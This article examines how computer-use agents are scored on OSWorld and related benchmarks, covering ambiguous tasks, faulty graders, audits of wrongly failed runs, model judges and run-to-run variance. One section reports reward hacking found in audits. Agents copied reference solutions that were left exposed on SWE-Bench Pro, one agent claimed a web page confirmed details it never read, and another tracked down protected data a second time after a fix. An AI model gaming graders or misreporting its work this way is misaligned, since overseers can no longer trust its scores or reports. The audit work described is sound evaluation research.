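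Fable 5's 86.0% in the official table is only one point above the five-run average that Anthropic published. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent's 90.2% has no second measurement to compare it with. Its 4.2-point lead over Fable 5, about 15 tasks, is harder to attribute to chance, but the agent also had a code channel that Fable 5 lacked.

### Epoch AI's review of every task

Epoch AI examined the tasks to find out what these scores measure, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer went through all 361 tasks that remained after excluding the eight that use Google Drive, and recorded whether a terminal alone was enough, whether code could replace much of the clicking, and whether the task had a serious error. A second reviewer checked a random sample, and the published percentages are based on how often the two agreed. These percentages are informed estimates by two people, published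 without a margin of error.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. One, for example, asks the agent to force-quit a frozen copy of Writer from the command line. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one spreadsheet task, which asks for each blank cell in a range to be filled with the value above it, the agent only has to find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of Python.

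Agents can run code even when the harness gives them no tool for it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, in such a harness, install Python spreadsheet packages and use them on a task about contact details. So "None" in the table above does not mean that an agent did everything by pointing and clicking.

In mid-2025, the best models without extra tools scored about 44%, and an agent could in principle have earned all of that on tasks that need little clicking. But even if Fable 5 passed every one of the 45% of tasks that can be done largely without the graphical interface, it would still need to pass about three quarters of the others to reach 86%. So the best agents can now handle a good deal of ordinary clicking and typing, though their scores don't show how often they work this way.

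The tasks are also short. Abhyankar and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, counted the fewest clicks, key presses and text entries that each task requires. The median is six, the number needed to fill the background of an image with green in GIMP. About 12% of tasks require more than 20 actions and 5% require more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, requires 104.

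### Ambiguous instructions

The reviewers were surprised by how often the hardest part of a task was working out what the user wanted. In one task, the user asks the agent to align the first textbox to the right on slide 3, to the centre on slide 4 and to the left on slide 5. The agent first has to decide whether this means moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about which the user meant.

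The slides make it harder because on two of them, several textboxes are grouped into a single object. "The first textbox" could then mean the top box or the whole group, and the grouping might also suggest that the user wants to move the object. One reviewer considered the task too ambiguous to be fair, while the other guessed that the user wanted the text aligned within the top box of each group, which is what the grader checks for. An agent that can do all of these things in Impress still fails if it chooses another interpretation.

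Vague instructions are partly a fair test, because real users give them. The reviewers noticed that people who knew more about the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find a task hopelessly ambiguous. A good assistant should know these conventions too, but it could also ask what the user meant or say how it had read the request, and the grader gives no credit for either.

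Epoch AI did not count the ambiguous tasks because judging ambiguity is so subjective. It suggests that at most 28% of all the tasks are affected, since people completed 72% in the original study. That limit seems too low, because people can read an ambiguous instruction the intended way by luck, so some of the tasks they completed could also be ambiguous. The 28% is better understood as a limit on the share of tasks that people failed because of ambiguity.

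### Serious errors and live websites

The reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, even after the July 2025 repairs. They say this rate is normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the agent has to calculate a figure from a table, and the reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. In another, the user wants to know which films from the "IMDB Top 30 list" they have not seen, but the reviewers couldn't identify any such list.

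Errors in graders can raise or lower scores. In one task, the user wants to see cars available at Boston Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The grader also requires a time of 12 p.m. on both days, which the user never mentioned. An agent that enters 10 a.m. fails, even if the dates and the sorting are right.

One spreadsheet task starts with the sheet zoomed to 260%. The cells are so large that the user can't click on the right one and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent passes whether it picks 150% or an unreadable 10%.

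An error rate of 10% is about 36 tasks, more than twice the gap between Fable 5 and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent. It is also about as large as the share of tasks that the best agents still fail. If the broken tasks mostly reject correct work, many of the remaining failures may be grading errors, and some agents may be gaining points by learning what a faulty grader accepts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) provides some evidence that graders fail correct runs. In its audit of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

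Roughly 10% of the tasks rely on live websites. In one, the agent has to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader checks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a small redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

### What passing the human baseline means

Agent S3 achieved the first official score above the human baseline of 72.36% in December 2025, with 72.6%, a difference of less than one task. It made ten attempts at each task and submitted the one it judged best. With GPT-5 alone, this method raised its score from an average of 62.6% to 69.9%. The method depends on resetting the virtual machine between attempts, which users could rarely do on their own computers.

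This qualification now matters little for the overall result, because by late April 2026 Holo3 and Kimi K2.6 had both passed the human baseline without multiple attempts or a code channel. Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs, and Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% in one run, each with a limit of 100 steps. Today's best agents score 14 to 18 points above the baseline, a gap too large for chance or a change of harness to explain.

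But the comparison is uneven, because the students in the original study worked on the unrepaired 2024 versions of the tasks. The new graders accept more valid solutions, so the same students would probably score higher on the repaired tasks. XLANG Lab kept the students' original score as the baseline.

It also said that CoACT-1, which scored 60.76%, had reached 84.4% of human capability, a figure it got by dividing the score by 72. The same method would now give the Intelligence-Indeed Agent 125% of human capability. A ratio of success rates can't support such claims, because an agent can beat the students' average and still fail tasks that nearly all of them found easy.

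Epoch AI concludes that a model with a near-perfect score would be able to carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs. This seems about right, and the ability is already useful. Most office workers use Windows and Microsoft Office, but the reviewers suspect the difference matters little, because developers probably train their models on those systems too.

The score is also a poor guide to how an agent works. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether agents met them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The subgoal score may be lower because the agent sometimes reaches the right result without taking the expected steps, so the gap alone doesn't show that any of its OSWorld passes were undeserved.

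### Repair and comparability

XLANG Lab argues that leaving the tasks unrepaired would not have kept scores comparable either, because websites would have kept changing and each company would have kept fixing its own copy in private. A public repair with a published log of changes is better than several private ones. Private fixes still happen on the successor benchmark. OpenAI explains in a footnote on its launch page that its OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude models come from the official settings, because Anthropic had used modified tasks and grading in its own system card.

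Epoch AI praises the repair effort but considers it highly unusual to change a benchmark that is supposed to stay unchanged. If a repair makes a broken task solvable, scores rise even though no agent has improved. Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions. This is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's statement that it edited them only when absolutely necessary, unless many of the edits were tiny. Another 10% of the instructions changed between that release and Epoch AI's review.

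A rough comparison suggests that the July repairs did not raise scores much at the time. OpenAI's first computer-use agent scored 32.6% on the old tasks with a limit of 50 steps, according to Steel.dev. A closely related OpenAI model scored 31.3% on the repaired tasks with the same limit, in one run without extra tools. This is weak evidence, because the two models may not be identical. Better graders also make little difference to an agent that fails two thirds of the tasks through its own mistakes. For an agent that scores near 90%, broken tasks could account for a large part of the remaining failures, so later repairs may affect today's scores more than the July repairs affected scores in 2025.

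The official table dates each result but doesn't give the version of the tasks, and it lists scores from July 2025 alongside scores from August 2026. The climb from 44% to 86% is far too large to be explained by edits to a tenth of the instructions. Such edits could explain a gap of a few points between results from different months, and the only good way to check is to rerun the older model on the current tasks, as Anthropic did when it changed its harness.

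## Checking the graders: wrongly failed runs and unearned passes

Epoch AI estimated how many OSWorld tasks are faulty by reading the tasks. That doesn't show how often the faults change a result, because a flawed grader can still give the right verdict on most runs. Measuring this requires someone to replay finished runs and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Qian's team did this for 150 failed runs in the July 2026 audit *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*.

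### How the auditors chose and judged the runs

OSWorld supplied 57 of the 150 runs. The rest came from four web benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on images), AssistantBench (questions to answer on the open web) and WorkArena (office workflows on the business platform ServiceNow). The team used existing runs instead of running agents itself. The web runs came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection from 2025, and the OSWorld runs came from the published records of three agents on OSWorld-Verified. The team selected only runs with a score of zero and alternated between agents, or between applications for OSWorld, so that none would dominate the sample. It drew 158 runs in total, but used eight to calibrate the labelling rules and left those out of the results.

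Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Each model labeled each run as a genuine failure by the agent, a false negative (the agent succeeded but the grader rejected the result), a broken task that nobody could have completed, or unclear. For genuine failures, the model also identified the cause.

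The two models disagreed about the label or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people reviewed all of these, plus a random sample of 30 runs on which the models agreed. The groups worked separately and didn't see the models' answers. If the groups agreed, their label stood; otherwise, the majority of the four judgements decided. The team accepted the models' shared answer for the remaining 46 runs. This puts human effort where it is most useful, but those 46 answers could still contain mistakes that both models made.

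### Wrong verdicts on five benchmarks

The benchmarks wrongly recorded an agent failure in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen of these were false negatives and seven were broken tasks.

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | False negatives | Broken tasks | Genuine failures | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 10 (17.5%) | 8 | 2 | 47 | 0 |
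| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 5 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 3 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 (0.0%) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 23 (15.3%) | 16 | 7 | 122 | 5 |

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. For OSWorld, the same kind of interval runs from about 10% to 29%, and even WorkArena's observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since more than a third of the runs came from OSWorld.

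The kinds of error reflect how each benchmark works. WebArena compares many answers with an expected text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts, out of a forum's top ten, that recommended a single book. AssistantBench relies on the live web, where one agent met a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. OSWorld's eight false negatives were valid solutions that its graders still did not allow for after XLANG Lab's repairs.

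One of OSWorld's broken tasks concerns the computer's battery percentage. Linux lists batteries and chargers in a system folder, but that folder is empty in the released virtual machine because the simulated computer has no battery, so no agent could complete the task. An agent that correctly reported the problem would presumably still get zero, although OSWorld gives credit for such reports on its deliberately impossible tasks.

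The auditors also had the two models judge the runs again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives, down from 14, and Claude found 6, down from 10. A log of actions records what the agent tried to do, but a screenshot can show that it worked, so a judge without screenshots has little reason to overrule a grader that recorded a failure.

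The screenshots probably did matter, although some of these changes could be noise. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of model judges, found that rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6–9% of its verdicts, and the changes here were of similar size, at 12 or 13 out of 150 (8–9%). But noise should create new false negatives about as readily as it removes old ones, and both judges had at least 40% fewer with the screenshots. A benchmark that publishes only text logs therefore makes its own grading errors harder to find.

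### Why the agents really failed

For each of the 122 genuine failures, the auditors looked for the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

| Type of failure | Runs | Share | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that had no effect (36), stopping too early (8), checking the result wrongly or not at all (4) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Repeating a failed plan without finding another (20), breaking the instruction (18), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) |
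| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong place or control on the screen (9), invalid commands (6), losing earlier information (2) |
| Ambiguous | 8 | 6.6% | |
| Other | 6 | 4.9% | |

The largest single cause was repeating an action that did nothing. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

The first two types are hard to tell apart when an agent repeats itself. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent can't think of another approach, and as a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. The two can look identical on a recording, so which of them ranks first means little. The small share of execution errors is more certain, because it would be only about 20% even if all eight ambiguous runs were execution errors.

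This is quite different from 2024, when Xie and colleagues found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failed OSWorld runs they examined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier team counted any inaccurate click in a run and the auditors counted only the decisive mistake. Still, agents have clearly become better at clicking accurately. Failing to notice that a click did nothing now seems to be the more common problem, at least for the agents in this sample, many of which date from 2025 or earlier.

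### How firm the 15.3% is

Researchers often measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models reached 0.71 on whether a verdict was right, but only 0.41 on the causes of failure. The two human groups reached 0.59 on the 104 runs they reviewed. Agreement between a human group and a model was lower, at 0.19 to 0.32. These 104 runs include every run the models disagreed on, so agreement on ordinary runs should be higher.

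Claude judged that 7.7% of the 104 failed runs should have passed. On the same runs, GPT-5.5 and one human group each put the figure at 13.5%, and the other human group put it at 20.2%. The confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% accounts only for chance in which runs the team sampled, not for the possibility that other reviewers would have set a different standard for success.

The audit also didn't check any runs graded as passes. It can show that graders reject some good work, but not whether scores are too low overall, because graders may also accept bad work.

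### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent completes a share s of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share f of correct results but makes no other mistakes. The agent's score is then s(1 − f). The share of recorded failures that were actually correct results is sf / (1 − s(1 − f)). The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 tasks when f is 5%.

| Tasks truly completed | Wrongly failed | Score | Recorded failures | Share of failures that are wrong |
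|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 38.0% | 620 | 3% |
| 700 | 35 | 66.5% | 335 | 10% |
| 900 | 45 | 85.5% | 145 | 31% |
| 980 | 49 | 93.1% | 69 | 71% |

The grader is equally strict in every row and never lowers an agent's score by more than five points. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes and produce more correct work that the grader can reject, so wrong verdicts make up a growing share of the failures. These verdicts account for a minority of the weakest agent's failures but most of the strongest agent's, so a developer who studies the strongest agent's failures will learn mostly about the grader.

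The 17.5% for OSWorld therefore doesn't apply to other agents. False negatives alone were 8 of the 57 OSWorld failures, or 14%. If the audited agents had scored 60%, about 5.6 of the 40 failures per 100 tasks would be false negatives. The agents would have completed about 65.6 tasks, and the graders would have rejected about 8.6% of their correct work.

At that rate, a perfect agent would score only 91.4%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0%, would really be completing about 94% of the tasks, and the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which scored 90.2%, would be completing nearly 99%. That last figure seems implausibly high. The graders probably fail the best agents' correct work less often than this, perhaps because of later repairs or because those agents produce the kind of result that the graders are written to accept. Still, false negatives could plausibly lower the top scores by several percentage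 points.

Repeating the runs wouldn't remove this error. A grader that rejects a valid solution will reject it every time, so the average of ten runs is just as biased as a single run. Two equally capable agents can also get different scores if one more often uses the solutions that the graders accept.

False positives raise scores. If the grader in the table also passes 5% of incorrect results, the weakest agent gains 30 tasks and scores 41.0%, slightly above its true success rate. The agent that truly completes 900 tasks gains only five, because it produces few incorrect results. With a fixed error rate, false positives therefore mainly inflate the scores of weak agents. But the rate may be higher for more capable agents, because they are also better at finding loopholes.

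### Passes that an agent did not earn

Luo, Luu and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI looked for unearned passes among 3,810 runs that had passed. Their study, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (September 2026), covers five benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software), SWE Atlas TW (writing software tests), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work), MCP Atlas (using online tools) and Agents' Last Exam (professional work). It does not include OSWorld.

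Luo and colleagues call a pass unearned if the agent got full credit without showing the ability that the task was meant to test. They call such a pass a violation only if the record shows a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. Other unearned passes mostly point to a weak grader. In one, the agent read only the opening words of a web page, claimed that the page confirmed details it had never seen, and still passed.

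A program first scans each run for warning signs. A language model then reads the run and labels it, treating a pass as legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise. A second model tries to refute the label, looking for a violation if the first accepted the pass and testing the evidence if the first rejected it. When the two disagree, a third model decides. This changed 7.9% of the labels.

Two of the researchers checked this procedure by labelling only 39 runs. They agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them, but kappa was only 0.25 because one label was so common that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. With unearned passes divided into violations and others, they agreed on 31 runs, and the models gave the same label as the researchers in all 31. The procedure therefore seems sound on clear cases, but the check provides little evidence about disputed ones.

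The table shows the range of results across models. The researchers compared models from the same company only on tasks that every model in the comparison had passed, and used smaller sets of tasks for some of the newest models.

| Benchmark | Models | Passed tasks per model | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | 36–104 | 0–73.5% | 4.2–73.5% |
| MCP Atlas | 6 | 184–295 | 0–3.8% | 0.5–5.4% |
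| SWE Atlas TW | 6 | 41–50 | 0–10.0% | 0–14.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 7 | 67–78 | 0–12.8% | 0–12.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4 | 21–24 | 4.2–12.5% | 4.2–47.6% |

SWE-Bench Pro stands out because many of its test environments left the reference solution where the agent could access it. The share of passed tasks with violations on this benchmark rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The highest figure for Agents' Last Exam, 47.6%, represents only 10 of 21 tasks, and eight of those ten showed no evidence of deliberate exploitation.

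These rates describe particular test runs rather than the models' general tendencies. Network access and the number of attempts varied between models. The researchers do not attribute the recent drop to better-behaved models, because a change in the test environment could also have caused it.

Of the 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the Claude comparison, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer than Fable 5. On 12 of those 13, Fable 5's pass had been a violation. A model that stops taking the shortcut, or can no longer reach it, scores lower and looks less capable than its predecessor.

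Closing a loophole also took more than blocking the route an agent had used. After one repair, Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded shortcut and it failed, as intended. But in one of seven fresh attempts, an agent found the same protected information elsewhere in the environment. The team removed the second copy, and an agent passed legitimately in a later attempt.

None of this shows how often agents get unearned passes on OSWorld, where they could in principle download the public reference files. Finding out would require the same kind of audit of passing OSWorld runs.

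### OSWorld-Pro: grading each step

Dong's team at NVIDIA released OSWorld-Pro in September 2026 to grade how an agent works through a task as well as the final result. It has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals, an average of 9.2 per task, and each subgoal depends on the ones before it. The tasks are new and use 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld. Of these tasks, 117 involve less common programs, 109 need at least four applications, and 79 run on other versions of Linux or with unfamiliar desktops.

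In the annotation guide's example, a user wants to complete four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the New Slide button, the annotator records which subgoal the step is aimed at (the second), whether that subgoal is feasible, and whether the step advances or completes it. An agent that adds and titles the slide but never saves the file has completed three of the four subgoals, but a grader that looks for the new file would not find it.

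People spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs in this way, producing 67,264 labels. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. The human labels were then used to test model judges, and the best of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the benchmark. It reads a whole run in one request, which can include hundreds of screenshots.

An agent passes an OSWorld-Pro task only if it completes every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of stricter grading, because OSWorld-Pro has different, mostly longer tasks and a limit of 250 steps instead of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on OSWorld-Pro with 77.7%, but it passed only six more tasks than Opus 5, and each model was run once. Some open-weight models have much larger gaps between the two benchmarks. MiniMax M3 scores 75.2% on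 OSWorld and 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, so its OSWorld score is a poor guide to how it handles longer tasks and unfamiliar desktops.

The step labels reveal several things that a final state can't:

- **Wasted effort.** In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions that had nothing to do with the goal.
- **Weak skills.** Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Opus 4.8. For dragging and moving the pointer, Claude models improved from 41% with Opus 4.7 to 74% with Opus 4.8.
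- **Giving up.** Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on a subgoal that turned out to be infeasible, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.
- **Near misses.** GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of feasible subgoals and Opus 5 only 85.6%, yet Opus 5 passed slightly more tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it had usually done more of the work.

### New errors from model judges

These findings depend on the accuracy of the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the right final status for 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% that a second human achieved. It did much worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, with a macro-F1 score of 61.9 against 91.6 for people, and whether a step made progress, with 74.7 against 94.1. Macro-F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight. The figures on wasted effort and giving up depend on these two kinds of label, which the judge gets wrong most often.

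Small judging errors also add up when a pass requires every subgoal. If the judge were right 94.1% of the time on each of nine subgoals, independently, it would label all nine correctly in only 58% of tasks. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in difficult runs. However, Dong's published checks cover steps, subgoals and the share of subgoals completed, but not the pass-or-fail verdicts used to calculate the headline score.

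Model judges tend to be lenient. When Sun and colleagues tested 27 of them for *OSReward* on 1,019 runs that people had labelled, the best was right 89.7% of the time. On a set of especially difficult runs, it was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a judge that failed every run. Two thirds of all errors were passes given to unfinished tasks. The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work, so a confident claim of success could mislead them. OSWorld-Pro's judge also reads the agent's reasoning, but it may be harder to fool because it has to check each subgoal separately.

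Other judges are too strict. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record pairs of similar tasks, with a median length of 121 steps, and then swapped the instructions so that competent work no longer matched the request. In one recording, the person draws a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then colours and exports it correctly. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, averaged 80.9% accuracy across valid and invalid runs on the harder part of the benchmark, but it rejected 28% of the valid ones. A smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, rejected only 6% of the valid runs when it received the whole recording at once, but it accepted 38% of the invalid ones. An agent's score could therefore change considerably with the choice of judge.

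Letting the judge inspect the computer as well as the screenshots helps. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of judge on OSWorld. A judge that read the run once passed 27.9% of the runs that the official grader had failed, while one that could also open files and query the machine passed 13.9%. The researchers count these passes as the judge's errors, but some may be the grader's. If 14% of OSWorld's recorded failures were actually successes, as in Qian's sample, even a flawless judge would pass about that share of the failed runs.

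A benchmark can also use scripts for whatever a program can check and use a model judge only for the rest. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) does this, and model judges supply 11.53% of its total score. Its developers accept a judge's prompt only after testing it on correct results and on incorrect ones that look similar.

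## Repeating, replaying and changing the same tasks

Even with a perfect grader, a single run shows only whether an agent succeeded once, on one version of a task. Researchers have therefore run the same tasks several times to see how consistent agents are, and changed the tasks to see whether success depends on details that the benchmark keeps fixed.

### Consistent and erratic agents

If an agent attempts each of 100 tasks five times and always solves the same 80, it succeeds on all five attempts for 80% of the tasks, while an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would do so for only about 33% (0.8^5).

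The measures pass@k and pass^k capture this difference. If a benchmark has N tasks and the agent solves task i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then:

- pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k] (at least one success)
- pass^k = (1/N) Σ p_i^k (k successes out of k)

With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the agent always solves or always fails each task.

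| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

The erratic agent scores much higher on pass@5 and much lower on pass^5. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@k suits code generation, where a failed draft changes nothing and a tester can pick the draft that works. They consider it a poor fit for computer use, because a failed run may already have sent an e-mail or overwritten a file.

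Nobody knows p_i, so researchers estimate pass@k and pass^k from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. For one task, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). If two of three runs succeed, only one of the three possible pairs of runs contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 1/3. Squaring the observed success rate would give 4/9, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

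### How far chance can move a score

A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to include. If the tasks are independent draws from a larger set of similar ones, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the success rate and N is the number of tasks. For an agent that scores 85% on 361 OSWorld tasks, the margin is 3.7 percentage points either way. For one that scores 20% on a benchmark with 108 tasks, it is 7.5 points.

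That margin applies to the agent's score on other tasks of the same kind. Rerunning the same tasks usually changes the score less, because tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add no variation. The consistent agent would score exactly 80% every time, while the erratic agent's scores would have a standard deviation of four points. Real agents fall in between. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% on OSWorld. Its scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points if it were equally likely to succeed on every task, but the measured standard deviation was 1.5 points.

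An agent can get the same score in two runs while passing a different set of tasks. In a check for *ComponentBench* (2026), a version of GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two runs on 278 tasks, but the outcome differed on 17.3% of them, or about 48 tasks, half changing from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next piece of text, did not remove the variation, partly because the hardware's parallel arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small differences then grew into different solutions. One of the better agents, based on the model Devstral 2, had an average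 success rate of 63.5%. Its rate was 76.2% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed (pass@5) and 49.1% when all five had to (pass^5).

The simple margin of error is probably too small for desktop benchmarks, since tasks in the same program draw on the same skills and an agent tends to pass or fail them together. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark with this kind of structure. Intervals that allowed only for variation between repeated runs contained the true score 17% of the time, rather than the intended 95%. Allowing for different starting conditions raised this to 56%, and allowing for different types of task raised it to 95%.

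They also describe three runs per task as typical, which is very few for judging any single task. If an agent succeeds all three times, its true success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 100%, according to the Wilson interval, a method that works for small samples.

### Six agents, three runs per task

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents perform inconsistently on OSWorld. In ten runs, Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time.

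In experiments published in April 2026, they ran 361 tasks three times per condition. They tested three strong models (GPT-5 in Agent S3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5) and three small open-weight ones (Qwen3-VL-8B, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5-7B). They used the small models only in the experiments on randomness inside the model.

The team compared conditions task by task with two statistical tests. McNemar's test counts the tasks that the agent solves in all three runs under one condition but not under the other. If b tasks become fully reliable and c tasks stop being so, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). A net gain of 20 tasks gives a statistic of 10, above the significance threshold of 3.84, if 30 tasks improve and 10 get worse, but only 2 if 110 improve and 90 get worse. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes per task, so it also detects smaller improvements, such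 as from one success to two.

#### Randomness and changes to the desktop

The team first removed the small models' randomness by setting the temperature to zero and making the computation repeatable. This did not reliably help. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. When each model also had to follow the same written plan in every run, the share rose to 21.9% for Qwen and 18.8% for OpenCUA, but fell to 16.9% for UI-TARS.

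Removing the agent's own randomness also didn't make the results repeatable. Without it, OpenCUA averaged a 25.9% success rate but solved only 18.0% of tasks in every run. The two figures would have been equal if the computer had also behaved identically each time, so much of the remaining inconsistency probably came from things like loading times and live websites.

Next, the team gave the strong models desktops with a different wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, set of icons and time zone. Claude's share of tasks solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed. In 2024, moving or covering windows hurt an agent far more, but those changes were more disruptive. A new time zone could change the right answer to a request about "tomorrow", though the team treats all five changes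 as cosmetic.

#### Clearer instructions, retries and plans

Changing the instructions had larger effects. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction to state what the grader checks. People then corrected 25 of the rewrites, because 20 made the task impossible and five gave away the answer. In a separate experiment, agents kept the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. They received either a message saying only that they had failed or feedback from a model playing the user. Each cell below gives the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

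| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |
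| Clarified, with a refined plan | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

Clarification helped every model, GPT-5 most of all, but it mostly raised the average instead of making the agents more consistent. The gap between GPT-5's two figures narrowed only from 12.2 to 10.5 points, and Kimi's widened from 15.1 to 17.3, though Claude's shrank from 9.0 to 5.8.

Some of the instructions were ambiguous. A user who asks to add a note to a slide could mean a comment or speaker notes, and "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could apply to one document or to all future ones. In other cases, the rewritten instruction made up for a faulty grader. One user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the grader accepts only a list of three. When the user asked for three addresses instead, the agent went from no successes in three runs to success in all three, although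 it had not become more reliable.

Retries with feedback worked best, raising Kimi's share of tasks solved every time from 35.7% to 63.4%. About half of this gain came from just telling the agent that it had failed and letting it try again. Outside a benchmark, a user would have to inspect the result to know that the agent had failed. The simulated user also knew what the grader checked for, and sometimes named the exact setting to change.

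With its last remedy, the team tried to reduce variation in the agents' plans. A model compared successful and failed runs of a task and wrote advice and a plan for the next attempt. After two rounds of this, GPT-5 solved 65.1% of the tasks every time, up from 57.6% with clarified instructions alone. Kimi gained about four percentage points and Claude lost one. The team suspects that Claude did worse because it tends to solve tasks with code, and the model that wrote the advice often couldn't see what the code had changed. GPT-5's gain is also hard to interpret because its plans came from earlier attempts at the same tasks it was then tested on.

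#### A more consistent agent in late 2026

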